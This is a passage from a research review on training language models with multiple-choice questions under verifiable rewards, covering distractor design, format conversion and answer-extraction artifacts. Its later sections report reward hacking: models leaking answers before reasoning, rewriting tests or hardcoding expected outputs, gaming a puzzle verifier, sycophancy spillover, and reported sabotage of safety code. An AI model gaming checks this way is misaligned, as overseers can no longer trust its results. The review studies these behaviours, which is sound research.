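Differences in the training mixture explain another part of the disagreement. Half of the questions in Akter and colleagues' mixture were free-form even before they deleted any options, so both of their models had to produce answers during training. In the image experiments, adding ordinary free-form questions undid the loss from multiple-choice training. VL-Rethinker and Mixed-R1, two public models that other groups trained on data that was a little under half multiple-choice, scored 29.6% and 28.6% on the same free-form tests, close to the 29.5% of the 7B model trained on both formats. Guo and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions alone, but they had no test that could have detected a loss in free-form answering.

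The number of options doesn't explain why the medical and image results differ so much, since four-option questions were the norm in both the medical experiments and much of the general mixture, where conversion also had small effects. It does help explain the satellite result, where the "free-form" questions mostly had two possible answers and the "multiple-choice" ones had thousands of possible selections. The format whose full-credit answers were harder to guess did slightly better there, as it did in the general mixture.

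Differences between verifiers are harder to assess. ReVeL's grading was nearly always right on test responses. Akter and colleagues required an exact match with the reference answer. They acknowledge that this is brittle, yet their free-form model did at least as well as the mixed one. Guo and colleagues don't describe how their verifier graded the converted answers. If it rejected medical synonyms, as a simple string match would, their results understate what conversion could achieve.

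All of these format comparisons used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Raman and colleagues found that larger models gain a lot from seeing the options, so these models would probably get many multiple-choice questions right in every rollout and learn nothing from them. They could still learn from the same questions without options, so conversion might matter more for large models than it did in these experiments.

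## When do multiple-choice questions work as training data?

Some researchers have kept the multiple-choice format but changed the options so that guessing and elimination work less often. Others have used the format to create training questions from material that a program could not otherwise grade, such as proofs, textbook explanations and creative writing. Both approaches have improved models, sometimes on tests without answer options.

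### Matching the number of options

Adding options is the obvious way to make guessing harder. Guo and colleagues tested this with 9,417 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, setting aside 1,413 for testing. They randomly removed distractors to make versions of every question with two, four, six, eight and ten options. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B on each version and tested every trained model on all five. The table gives Llama's accuracy in percent.

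| Options in training | 2-option test | 4-option test | 6-option test | 8-option test | 10-option test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.3 | 67.8 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 52.4 |
| 4 | 80.0 | 70.0 | 63.8 | 57.4 | 56.2 |
| 6 | 79.6 | 69.6 | 64.1 | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| 8 | 76.8 | 69.7 | 63.9 | 60.9 | 58.2 |
| 10 | 77.0 | 69.8 | 63.3 | 60.2 | 58.6 |

On every test, the model trained with the same number of options scored best. Many of the differences are smaller than the sampling error of a little over one point per score, but the gap between 52.4% and 58.6% on the ten-option test is larger. Ten-option training did 3.3 points worse than two-option training on the two-option test, so a lower chance of guessing correctly during training is not all that matters.

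Guo and colleagues conclude that training with more answer options than the test has is generally safer than training with fewer, though this depends on the model. They compare scores after rescaling them within each test, but in plain percentage points the result for Qwen is the opposite. Training with two options lowered its score on the ten-option test by 3.4 points, while training with ten lowered its score on the two-option test by 8.9 points.

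The same problem occurred with a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. Training on two-option questions raised its score from 81.9% to 86.1% on the two-option test, but only from 62.6% to 62.9% on the ten-option test. Training on ten-option questions raised its score by 1.9 points on the two-option test and 5.3 points on the ten-option test.

Models trained on two-option questions lose accuracy partly because they learn to favor A and B, the only answers that earn reward in training. When Guo and colleagues spread the correct answers evenly over the letters A to J, these models chose A and B too often, while models trained on ten-option questions used all the letters about equally. Labeling the two training options with random letters from A to J would show how much of the lost accuracy comes from this bias.

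Developers who know the test's format can train on questions in the same format. Guo and colleagues had the models write eight more distractors for each two-option question and trained them on the expanded questions. This raised Llama's score on the ten-option test from 52.4% to 56.1%, about 60% of the way to its score after training on the original ten options. Qwen slightly exceeded its score with the original options (50.7% compared with 50.1%). Distractors from a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, worked no better than the models' own. If the test's format is unknown, a mixture of formats is a reasonable choice. Llama trained on equal shares of all five versions averaged 66.0% over the five tests, level with the best single version.

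### Distractors that the model would choose

Adding options matters less if the model can dismiss most of them at a glance. Guo and colleagues measure the strength of a distractor by how often it attracts a model that gets the question wrong. They sample eight answers a₁ to a₈ to a question and, for each distractor oⱼ, compute

$$\hat{s}_j = \frac{\text{number of answers that choose } o_j}{\text{number of wrong answers}}$$

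If three of the eight answers are right, three are B and two are D, then B has a strength of 0.6, D has 0.4 and the other distractors have zero. If all eight answers are right, every distractor has a strength of zero.

They then cut each MMLU-Pro question down to the correct answer and one distractor, chosen by how strong it was for the model they were about to train. They evaluated all of these models on the ten-option test.

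| Distractors in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The weakest one | 49.4 | 39.9 |
| One at random | 52.4 | 46.7 |
| The strongest one | 53.2 | 47.0 |
| All nine | 58.6 | 50.1 |

Llama scored 3 points lower and Qwen almost 7 points lower with the weakest distractors than with randomly chosen ones. Guessing can't explain these drops, because every two-option question has a 50% chance rate. The strongest distractors raised scores by less than a point over randomly chosen ones, which could be chance, so the evidence that they help is weaker than the evidence that weak distractors do harm.

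Guo and colleagues also say that strong distractors make training effective even with two options. Strong distractors do work better than weak ones, but the best two-option training still left Llama 5.4 points behind ten-option training. Always including the strongest of the nine distractors is not the main reason ten-option questions do better. A randomly chosen distractor is the strongest only one time in nine, yet in the table, using the strongest one in every two-option question reduced the 6.2-point gap between the formats by only 0.8 points.

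The weakest distractors also led to shorter responses during training, probably because a policy that can reject an absurd option in one sentence gains nothing by working out the answer.

A distractor's strength depends on the model, because one model may often choose an option that another easily rules out. When Guo and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.1, a far larger model than Llama, to pick the strongest distractors, Llama scored 51.1%, slightly below its score with random ones. The difference is too small to be conclusive, but it suggests that developers don't need a stronger model to pick distractors.

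### Iterative Distractor Curation

Guo and colleagues used this measure to develop Iterative Distractor Curation, a method for improving existing questions, and applied it to the four-option medical questions in MedQA. The model they are about to train answers each question several times, giving only a letter. A second model, Qwen2.5-32B by default, replaces any distractor the first model never picks and keeps writing replacements until all three distractors attract some wrong answers. It then writes one candidate per round, which replaces the weakest distractor if it attracts a larger share of the wrong answers.

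After seven rounds, the method keeps the version of the question with the most effective distractors. If several versions tie, it keeps the one the model got right least often. It fills any empty places with the original distractors. The whole procedure takes about an hour and a half on eight GPUs, compared with 18 to 20 hours for the training itself.

A method that searches for tempting wrong answers can easily produce correct ones, so a language model compares every new distractor with the correct answer and rejects it if the two mean the same thing. In 35,000 rounds on 5,000 questions, it rejected 652 candidates from 222 questions (4.4%). Many of the rejected candidates were medical synonyms for the correct answer.

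The check is too narrow because its instructions are to reject only distractors that mean the same as the correct answer. In the earlier example, which asks for a symptom of influenza, "cough" would pass as a distractor for "fever" because the words mean different things, although both answers are correct. The method would also tend to keep such an option, since a knowledgeable model would often choose it, and training would then penalize the model for a correct answer.

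Guo and colleagues' worked example doesn't show the method improving a question. The question is about a man who develops an abnormal heart sound after a heart attack, and the model originally answered it correctly every time. After several rounds of replacement, the three distractors labeled as new and effective are word for word the original three. This may be a mistake in preparing the example. If it isn't, options that had never fooled the model fooled it when it answered again, so the measure of distractor strength must be noisy.

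The averages over five medical tests are more encouraging.

| Training | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4 | 48.6 |
| Original questions | 40.9 | 49.5 |
| Curated distractors | 42.6 | 51.9 |

Guo and colleagues' headline gains of 3.2 and 3.3 points are improvements over the untrained models. Compared with training on the original questions, the gains are 1.7 and 2.5 points. (They would be larger if the repeated runs discussed earlier, in which training on the original questions had no effect, are labeled correctly.)

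Llama did slightly better still, at 52.5%, when it wrote its own distractors, so the improvement can't come only from knowledge that a stronger model put into the options. Qwen2.5-14B scored 1.2 points higher with its own distractors than with the original questions. In a separate experiment on law questions, the gain was 2.7 points, which is only about three more correct answers on a test of about a hundred questions.

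Only one of these tests, PubMedQA, lists no options, so the results give little evidence about whether training with better distractors teaches a model to answer questions that have no options. Compared with training on the original questions, Qwen's PubMedQA score rose by 1.5 points and Llama's fell by 0.2.

### Golden Goose: hiding a step of the reasoning

*Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna et al., 2026) makes multiple-choice questions from the proofs and textbook explanations that most dataset builders leave out. Given a problem and its written solution, GPT-5 removes several important consecutive steps and writes plausible alternatives to them. The model being trained sees the solution with the gap and chooses the text that belongs there.

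One of their examples is an explanation of what happens when ammonia solution is added to copper sulfate. The missing step is the reaction of ammonia with water, which produces ammonium and hydroxide ions. In one distractor, ammonia becomes ammonium and a free electron. Another produces an oxide ion instead of hydroxide. Neither has the same number of hydrogen atoms on both sides, so a model could reject them by counting atoms, without working out which reaction belongs in the explanation.

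This kind of elimination was a serious problem with only three options. Lu and colleagues tested the formats on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, and most of the math questions were too easy for it. The model tended to look for flaws in the options instead of inferring the missing steps. With nine options, it had to reject eight wrong ones within the same limit on response length, and over 70% of the questions produced both right and wrong rollouts.

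They also tried asking the model to write the missing steps itself, with another model as judge. On more than 83% of these questions, all 16 rollouts failed, so there was nothing to learn from. This happened mainly because the model ignored the gap and solved the whole problem from scratch. Since the model was failing to follow an unusual instruction, the result doesn't show that free-form questions in general would have been too hard.

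The 70% figure for nine options also needs care. A model that guessed blindly among nine options 16 times per question would produce a mixture of right and wrong answers on 85% of questions. A mixed group means that the question will change the model, but whether the change is useful depends on the results of training.

Lu and colleagues made over 700,000 of these questions from math, coding and science texts. They added the questions to the training data of two models that had stopped improving much on an existing set of 136,000 problems. The table shows how many percentage points each model's scores changed with further training.

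| Model | Subject | Existing problems only | With the new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Mathematics | +0.63 | +2.71 |
| 1.5B | Coding | +0.95 | +2.12 |
| 1.5B | Science | +0.13 | +3.48 |
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | −1.29 | +2.18 |
| Qwen3-4B | Coding | +0.43 | +2.24 |
| Qwen3-4B | Science | −1.52 | +2.40 |

The math and coding results are the most interesting because those tests require an answer or a working program and list no options. Choosing the missing steps of a solution apparently helped the models write their own. The science results are less informative about this because the test, GPQA Diamond, is multiple choice. Lu and colleagues also point to gains on logic puzzles, which the new questions don't cover, but Qwen3-4B improved almost as much on the puzzles with the existing problems alone (81.1% compared with 81.3%).

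Qwen3-4B trained for 270 further steps with the new questions but for only 156 without them. In a separate experiment, however, Lu and colleagues trained the model from the start for 200 steps, and it performed better throughout with the new questions in the mixture.

A more important limitation is that the comparison was with problems the models had largely exhausted. The 1.5B model still produced both right and wrong rollouts on only about a quarter of them. New free-form problems might have helped just as much. The experiments show that multiple-choice questions can be useful when those aren't available, which is the situation the method is meant for.

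Lu and colleagues also made 180,000 questions from web pages about cybersecurity. They removed every question that the model got right in all 16 rollouts, because some of the gaps were easy to fill from the surrounding text. After 100 training steps, Qwen3-4B's average on three multiple-choice cybersecurity tests rose from 74.6% to 79.0%. More than three-quarters of the gain came from one of the tests.

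### Later work with the same kind of question

A separate group, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), has since applied the idea to medicine and cybersecurity in *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis*. Their main aim was to train models to answer in languages other than English, but they also added a useful safeguard to the original method. A program checks that the correct option is an exact quotation from the passage.

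We can see what the questions contribute by comparing the models trained only on general reasoning data with those also trained on English passages with gaps.

| Model and subject | English tests, general data | English tests, with passages | Korean tests, general data | Korean tests, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, medicine | 51.4 | 52.2 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medicine | 51.7 | 56.6 | 22.7 | 26.6 |
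| SmolLM3-3B, cybersecurity | 64.9 | 67.0 | 50.2 | 54.6 |

Two of the three models improved clearly, but Qwen barely did. Some of the improvement may come from the additional training data that the extra questions provided, or from practice with the format, since these tests are also multiple choice.

In these comparisons, Park and colleagues always mixed the passages with math, coding, science and instruction-following problems to keep the models from overfitting to the format and losing the ability to reason freely. They report that training was more stable with the mix.

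NVIDIA used a similar mixture for one stage of a much broader training program. The stage lasted about 70 steps, and its data was 55% multiple-choice science and technology questions, 30% practice with software tools and 15% practice in producing structured output. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that no benchmark got worse and that scores improved on tests of knowledge, tool use and following instructions. The questions came from the training data of *Nemotron 3 Nano*, whose developers had generated them from reference documents. Since all three kinds of data were present throughout, the results don't show what the multiple-choice questions contributed.

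### Choosing the better of two responses

Creative writing has no reference answer, so developers usually train for it with a reward model, a neural network that scores each response. However, the model being trained can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduces VMR-RLVR, a method that makes multiple-choice questions from existing pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. The model reads the request and both responses in random order, reasons about them, and answers A or B.

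Here the task is to compare the options, which would be a shortcut in an exam question. The model has to decide what makes one response better than the other, and Zhang and colleagues hope that it will apply the same judgment to its own writing. The model could still use a shortcut, such as picking the longer response if better responses tended to be longer. It could also guess correctly half the time. Zhang and colleagues dropped pairs that the model already judged correctly more than 85% of the time, which left about 20,000 pairs.

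They compared this with ordinary training on a reward model, using the same number of examples and amount of compute. The scores are averages over seven tests of conversation, creative writing and following instructions, none of which ask the model to choose between responses.

| Model | Untrained | Reward model only | VMR-RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 32.7 | 37.5 | 40.8 |
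| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 29.0 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 35.4 | 37.9 | 38.4 |

The first two are reasoning models. The third, which is not, gained only half a point over the reward model, so the method may depend on the model already reasoning at length before it answers.

The 3.3-point gain for the 14B reasoning model is partly due to differences in training data. The reward-model run used general requests, while most of the VMR-RLVR data came from the paired responses. When both used requests from the same collections, the gain was 1.8 points. One test, AlpacaEval 2.0, accounts for almost half of the 3.3-point gain.

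The pairs also contain human or automated judgments that were not used in the reward-model run. To test whether these judgments alone explained the improvement, Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on the pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the better response more likely and the worse one less likely. The resulting model averaged 33.8, only about a point above the untrained model. Training the model to reason before choosing a response therefore made better use of the same judgments than direct preference optimization did.

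### Why the responses became shorter

In early experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained only on the two-response questions. They report that reasoning improved, but the responses after the reasoning stayed much shorter than with a reward model. Short responses were to be expected, because they measured this on the training questions, where the requested response is a single letter in a box. But a model trained only on these questions might also write very little when someone asks for a story.

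To prevent this, they added a small amount of reward-model training, on 5% of the requests and with a weight of 0.1. The final model's responses were about as long as those from ordinary reward-model training. The added training also makes the model's results harder to interpret, because it rewards good writing directly and the main comparison has no version without it.

Other kinds of questions can make a model's writing shorter too. In *Where and What to Reward* (2026), models trained with a verifier on math or general web questions averaged 434 to 440 tokens on open-ended chat requests, compared with 668 before training. Their responses to math problems stayed close to the original length. Training on math questions with a reward model instead of a verifier also shortened chat responses, to 400 tokens. The model trained with a reward model on chat requests averaged 729 tokens, because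 it had practiced on requests that call for long responses.

Here, the model may reason as much as before and then write less. This differs from the effect Guo and colleagues saw with weak distractors, where the model reasoned less because the questions had become too easy.

Another way to protect the reasoning is to reward it directly. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, trained a model on questions about sound recordings. A second model scored the reasoning against criteria such as whether it relied on what could be heard, and replaced any criterion that all rollouts met or all missed. The scoring favored longer reasoning, so they added a length penalty. The reasoning settled at a stable length instead of continually shrinking or growing. The method needs a capable judge during training, so it loses the main convenience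 of multiple-choice questions, which is that they can be graded by checking a letter.

### What the successful cases have in common

In all of these experiments, the wrong options had to be plausible enough to mislead the model being trained. Guo and colleagues selected directly for such options, Lu and colleagues used eight distractors instead of two, and Zhang and colleagues removed pairs that were too easy. Having many options helped in *Golden Goose*, but two were enough when both were complete responses to the same request.

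Most of the successful training also included other kinds of data. Lu and colleagues' main experiments kept the existing math and coding problems, Park and colleagues used general reasoning problems, and Zhang and colleagues kept some open-ended writing. Guo and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions alone, but they tested the models almost entirely on questions of the same kind. In Liu and colleagues' image experiments, free-form accuracy fell, but the loss disappeared when they added ordinary free-form questions, which is another reason to prefer a mixture.

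| Work | Model size | Training material | Tests | Comparison still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 7B to 14B | Exam questions, mainly medical | Almost all multiple choice | Tests that require the model to produce an answer |
| Lu and colleagues | 1.5B and 4B | Math, code, science and cybersecurity texts | Mostly free-form, except in science and cybersecurity | Equally fresh free-form problems |
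| Park and colleagues | 3B | Medical and cybersecurity texts | Multiple choice | The same passages in another format |
| Zhang and colleagues | 8B and 14B | Pairs of responses | Writing, conversation and instructions | The final method without a reward model |

Only Guo and colleagues compared training on their multiple-choice questions with training on free-form versions. In the other studies, free-form versions would have been difficult to grade or, in *Golden Goose*, mostly too hard for the model. Those studies support using multiple choice where there is no good free-form alternative, but they don't show that developers should add options to a math problem that has a reliable numerical answer.

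## Do option shortcuts carry over to questions without options?

A model that has earned rewards by elimination has nothing to eliminate when a question comes without options. It could still keep a related habit, such as naming an answer first and justifying it afterwards, or thinking of a few plausible candidates and picking one without working the problem out. Three tests, each stricter than the last, would show whether multiple-choice training leaves such a habit behind:

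1. The habit appears when similar questions use another answer format.
2. It appears in another kind of task, such as programming or writing.
3. It survives further training that doesn't reward it.

Accuracy often fell when Guo and colleagues changed only the number of options. This test is milder than the first because the model was still choosing from a list.

The format comparisons cover the first test only indirectly, because they measure accuracy and not the habit itself. In the ReVeL experiments, free-form accuracy dropped after training on multiple-choice questions alone and recovered when the researchers mixed in ordinary free-form questions. *Golden Goose* and VMR-RLVR provide similarly indirect evidence on the second test. Scores on programming and writing rose after training that included multiple-choice questions, so any bad habits the models picked up were too weak to cancel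 the benefit. None of the comparisons included the third test.

*Omni-Thinker* (2025), a paper on training one model for many kinds of task, includes a more direct version of the first test. Two copies of a model were trained on multiple-choice questions with GRPO. One had to finish with the letter of an option, the other with the full text of the answer. On MMLU-Pro with free-form prompts, the letter-trained copy scored 41% and the full-text copy 51%, but the letter-trained copy did slightly better with multiple-choice prompts.

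The paper suggests that practice with letters encourages shallow pattern matching. But if both copies saw the options during training, as the description implies, both could have used elimination, so elimination is an unlikely cause of the gap. Grading may matter more, because the training reward required an exact match with the reference text. Under such a rule, a model that has only practiced writing letters would lose points for small differences in wording. The letter-trained copy may not have become worse at free-form questions. In the paper's main results, the untrained model scores 41.5% on MMLU-Pro and the model trained on these questions scores 51.3%. If those results use the same free-form prompts, practice with letters left free-form accuracy roughly unchanged.

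### Answering first and reasoning afterwards

*Med-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest picture of a shortcut developing during multiple-choice training. The researchers used about 10,000 questions from a version of MedQA with more than four options per question. Their model had 3 billion parameters and had not yet been trained to follow instructions. A correct letter earned 1 and a wrong one 0. A response earned −1 if it didn't put its reasoning and answer in separate marked sections. The researchers describe six stages of training.

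| Stage | Typical responses |
|---|---|
| 1 | Short, without the required sections |
| 2 | Required sections present, very wordy |
| 3 | Required sections present, more concise reasoning |
| 4 | Answer given away at the start of the reasoning, then a brief explanation |
| 5 | Step-by-step reasoning placed before the reasoning section |
| 6 | Concise reasoning back in its section, with shortcuts still in some responses |

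In the fourth stage, the model might begin its reasoning by stating that the correct answer was C. Zhang and colleagues call this reward hacking, or earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend. They tried to penalize it, but the model then revealed the answer early in other ways. Penalizing wrong answers made the behavior more common. Similar patterns appeared in a 7-billion-parameter model.

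However, a response that began with its answer earned a point only if the answer was right, just like a response with careful reasoning. The behavior therefore suggests that reasoning improved accuracy too little on these questions for training to preserve it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is specific to multiple choice, because the options narrow the possible answers so much. They didn't test this by training on the same questions without options.

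The shortcuts became less common by the last stage but didn't disappear. This doesn't count as the third test, because the later training used the same questions and reward. The first test wasn't done either, since both evaluations were multiple choice. Despite the remaining shortcuts, the model scored about 8 points higher on health questions from MMLU-Pro, which weren't in the training data, than a version trained to imitate correct answers without any reasoning.

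In *Beyond Distillation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report large gains from similar data. They trained two Llama 3.1 models on 19,178 medical multiple-choice questions, about half of them from MedQA, and called the trained models AlphaMed. The table gives accuracy in percent on three of their six tests.

| Test | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 58.7 | 76.2 | 78.4 | 87.5 |
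| GPQA, medical questions | 42.7 | 58.4 | 55.7 | 77.5 |
| MedXpertQA | 13.0 | 22.1 | 21.3 | 32.6 |

All the training questions came from MedQA. AlphaMed's responses worked through cases step by step, although the reward checked only the final letter. The contrast with Med-RLVR may be due to AlphaMed's starting models, which were larger and already followed instructions. Zhang and colleagues had suggested that stronger or better-prepared models might avoid the shortcut. But a model can choose an option before it writes out the steps, so step-by-step responses are weak evidence that the shortcut was absent.

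AlphaMed's developers acknowledge that all of their tests had closed answers. They found that training on 2,400 easy questions was enough to match or beat an earlier medical reasoning model on several tests, but they warn that high scores on such tests may not reflect genuine reasoning. Their results show that multiple-choice training can greatly improve multiple-choice scores, but not how the model answers questions without options.

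The size of the gain varies a lot between research groups. The same 8B model gained only 3 points on MedQA in Guo and colleagues' experiments, compared with more than 17 here. The starting scores were nearly the same, so the difference probably comes from the training or from how each group read the trained model's answers.

### When the answer only moves to a new place

Benchmarks often use a program, called an extractor, to find the final answer in a response. Many extractors search first, or only, inside a box, the markup that mathematical texts use to frame a result. Training on mathematics often rewards boxed answers, so a model can score higher after training just because the extractor now finds its answers.

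In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured this effect on 500 ARC questions, using Qwen2.5-7B and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. On one question, both models correctly chose B, but the original model wrote its answer in a sentence and the trained model put it in a box. An extractor that read only boxed answers marked the original model wrong. The next table compares the gain measured with each of three extractors on the same responses.

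| Where the extractor looks | Gain in percentage points | Additional correct answers out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the box | 30.6 | 153 |
| In the box or wherever the text clearly states an answer (Lyu's extractor) | 9.8 | 49 |
| In the box, then for letters in the text | 1.0 | 5 |

The difference between the first two is 20.8 points, so 68% of the reported gain came from where the trained model wrote its answers. The remaining 9.8 points still overestimate the real improvement, because Lyu's extractor missed some of the original model's answers, mostly options written out on their own line, which the third extractor could read.

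Lyu then looked at four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. The average reported gain was 22.5 points, but it fell to 4.0 points when Lyu's extractor was used on the responses of both models in each pair. In the pooled results, 82% of the gain came from answer placement. That share was 77% when other language models read a sample of the responses and 56% with a public extractor that also searches the text, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the extractor.

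Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model trained with a different recipe, was an exception. Answer placement accounted for only 2.1% of its gain, with a 95% interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. The original model already boxed its answers when asked to, and the trained model rarely did so without being asked. A single pair of original and trained models isn't enough to tell whether size, the training recipe or the original model made the difference.

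Free-form mathematics is also less vulnerable to formatting effects, because models usually box their answers even before training. In *Where and What to Reward*, training on mathematics raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 by 8.2 points. Fewer formatting mistakes accounted for only 1.2 of those points, and better reasoning accounted for the rest.

The models also carried over the habit of boxing answers, which they practiced on free-form mathematics and then used on multiple-choice science questions. This is usually harmless because it changes where the answer appears, not which answer the model gives. But it can mislead researchers who compare formats, because a model can seem to have lost ability when the grader rejects the form of a correct answer. Researchers could check for this by regrading the saved responses with a different extractor, which requires no new training.

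Training a model to put its answers in one place can also make it ignore instructions to put them elsewhere. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to box its answers to grade-school math problems, then asked it to write them after four hash signs instead. Before this training, the model did so in 95% of its responses. After 100 training steps, that share had fallen by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five runs. Nearly all the responses that ignored the request boxed the answer.

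The fifth run differed only in its random seed, but in it the share rose by 2.5 points. Models trained to use hash signs still boxed their answers almost every time when asked, so the conflict went only one way. Chang and colleagues would have missed the problem if they had trained only the fifth model. Many comparisons between multiple-choice and free-form training rest on one run per format, so they could miss or exaggerate such a habit.

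### Does learning one exploit lead to others?

A broader concern is that rewarding any shortcut teaches a model to look for more of them. Most of the evidence comes from programming. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle that involved combining a set of numbers to reach a target. The models wrote the solution in one file and could also edit the file that tested it. They first imitated about 15,600 worked examples, 1.2% of which cheated. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for any solution that passed the test.

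The researchers then tested the models on HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark, and used another model to flag cheating. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share flagged rose from 3% before any training to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 4% to 41% for a version specialized in code. Qwen2.5-7B had cheated on the puzzles by rewriting the test, but on HumanEval the models copied the expected results into their programs. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general disposition to exploit rewards rather than one particular trick.

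Reinforcement learning contributed to this spread. In Qwen3-8B, the share flagged rose from 3% after the imitation stage to 17% after reinforcement learning. The cheating examples also mattered a great deal. Without the imitation stage, only two of eight models learned to cheat on the puzzles. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before the imitation stage, Qwen2.5-7B hardly cheated during the reinforcement learning that followed.

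Other studies have found that exploits spread further. Khalifa and colleagues describe 2025 work at Anthropic in which Claude models learned to cheat on coding tasks and later cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that training a model to game programming tasks raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy also raised the rate of gaming code, from 4.2% to 28.3%.

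*School of Reward Hacks* (2025) is weaker evidence about the effects of rewards because, according to Khalifa and colleagues, most of its training examples deliberately demonstrated reward hacking. It shows what models learn by imitating exploits, whereas a multiple-choice policy learns to eliminate options through trial and error.

Picking an option may also spread less than these exploits because elimination is an accepted way to answer a multiple-choice question, whereas rewriting a test defeats the purpose of the task. In one experiment, Khalifa and colleagues told a model to exploit the loophole during training, and it hardly cheated once they removed that instruction. This suggests that a behavior spreads less when the model learns it as acceptable in a particular setting. A model might likewise learn that elimination is appropriate when a question lists options and do nothing similar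 when it doesn't.

Another difference is that HumanEval's visible tests gave the models something new to exploit, whereas a free-form question has no options to eliminate. Rewriting a test is also more reliable than eliminating options, because a rewritten test always passes, while a model that eliminates options often still has to guess.

On the other hand, a model gets the same reward whether or not it earned it in an acceptable way, and the new form of cheating on HumanEval shows that an exploit can spread to a task where the original trick doesn't work. Khalifa and colleagues say it is still an open question whether reward hacking spreads beyond code. They point out that ordinary answer matching in mathematics leaves no natural loophole to study. None of these studies trained matching models on multiple-choice and free-form versions of the same questions and then compared how often they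 cheated elsewhere, so whether the findings on coding exploits apply to answer formats is untested.

### Shortcuts on questions without options

A model can sometimes pass without solving the problem even when a question has no options. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) uses logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains, says which of them go east, and asks for a general rule that explains why. If the eastbound train has a red car and the westbound one has a blue car, a suitable rule is that trains with red cars go east. A model can instead list the eastbound trains by name. The list doesn't explain why they go east, but it passes a verifier that only checks whether each train gets the right direction.

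To catch such answers, the researchers renamed the trains and checked the same rule again. A real rule still works because the cars haven't changed, but a list of names fails. The table shows how many answers out of 1,000 passed only the first check.

| Model | Shortcut answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 |
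| GPT-5 nano | 368 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 13 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral 3 | 0 |

More than 90% of the shortcuts were in the harder half of the puzzles. Some answers just listed the trains, while others were lists disguised as rules, such as a rule naming every car that belonged to an eastbound train.

Helff and colleagues link the shortcuts to RLVR because none of the models trained without it took them. The comparison is suggestive but imperfect, because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two OLMo 3 models trained with RLVR also took no shortcuts. OLMo 3.1, which had the same kind of training for longer, did take some.

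A controlled experiment provides better evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the puzzles, one with the original verifier and one with a verifier that renamed the trains. For about 250 steps, the first copy scored similarly under both verifiers. After that, its score under the original verifier kept rising while its score with renamed trains leveled off. By step 500, the gap was about 3.5 points on a scale with a maximum of 10. The second copy never developed a noticeable gap.

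Like elimination, the shortcut relied on material in the question to produce an answer that the verifier would accept, but the material was the names of the trains rather than a list of options. Conversion would not help with a problem like this, but a stricter verifier did. The experiment covers only one type of puzzle and one small model, and most free-form math questions contain nothing the model could copy as its answer.

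### Can later free-form training remove a habit?

Later free-form training would probably remove a habit of guessing, because guesses rarely earn reward without options. But this would only work on questions the model sometimes gets right, since a question that every rollout gets wrong leaves the habit unchanged. The training would also do little to remove habits that don't lower accuracy, such as boxing the answer or stating a known fact before explaining it.

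In the closest experiment, *Cog-DRIFT* (Chen, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) moved models gradually from multiple-choice to free-form questions. It used 958 math problems that Qwen3-4B had failed in all 64 attempts. Each problem started with four options. When at least half of the model's answers to it were right, the problem moved on to ten options, then to a hint that revealed part of the answer, and finally to the original free-form question. Even when the model was given options, it had to write out the answer instead of a letter.

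This sequence makes guessing less effective as training proceeds. A model that rules out two options and guesses among the rest is right 50% of the time with four options, which is just enough to move on to the next stage, but only 12.5% of the time with ten.

Qwen3-4B's average over six benchmarks rose from 35.9% to 40.9%, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's average rose from 13.2% to 17.7%. On hard free-form competition problems, Qwen kept improving under this sequence but leveled off when trained on a constant mixture of the four formats. The early practice with options evidently didn't prevent the models from improving at free-form questions.

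In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues trained models to imitate their own correct responses to the rewritten problems. The models solved 11.1% of the original free-form problems after practice with four options, 15.5% with ten options and 18.9% with partial answers. They had practiced on rewritten versions of these same problems, so they may have remembered some answers.

Imitating four-option solutions alone barely changed Qwen's scores on problems that weren't in the training data. Its score went from 15.7% to 14.8% on a set of hard competition problems and from 78.8% to 79.8% on MATH-500. This is somewhat reassuring, because many of the imitated solutions probably reached the right answer by luck. Accuracy on the four-option problems was only 33.8%. If the model guessed blindly whenever it couldn't solve a problem, about two-thirds of its correct responses would be lucky guesses.

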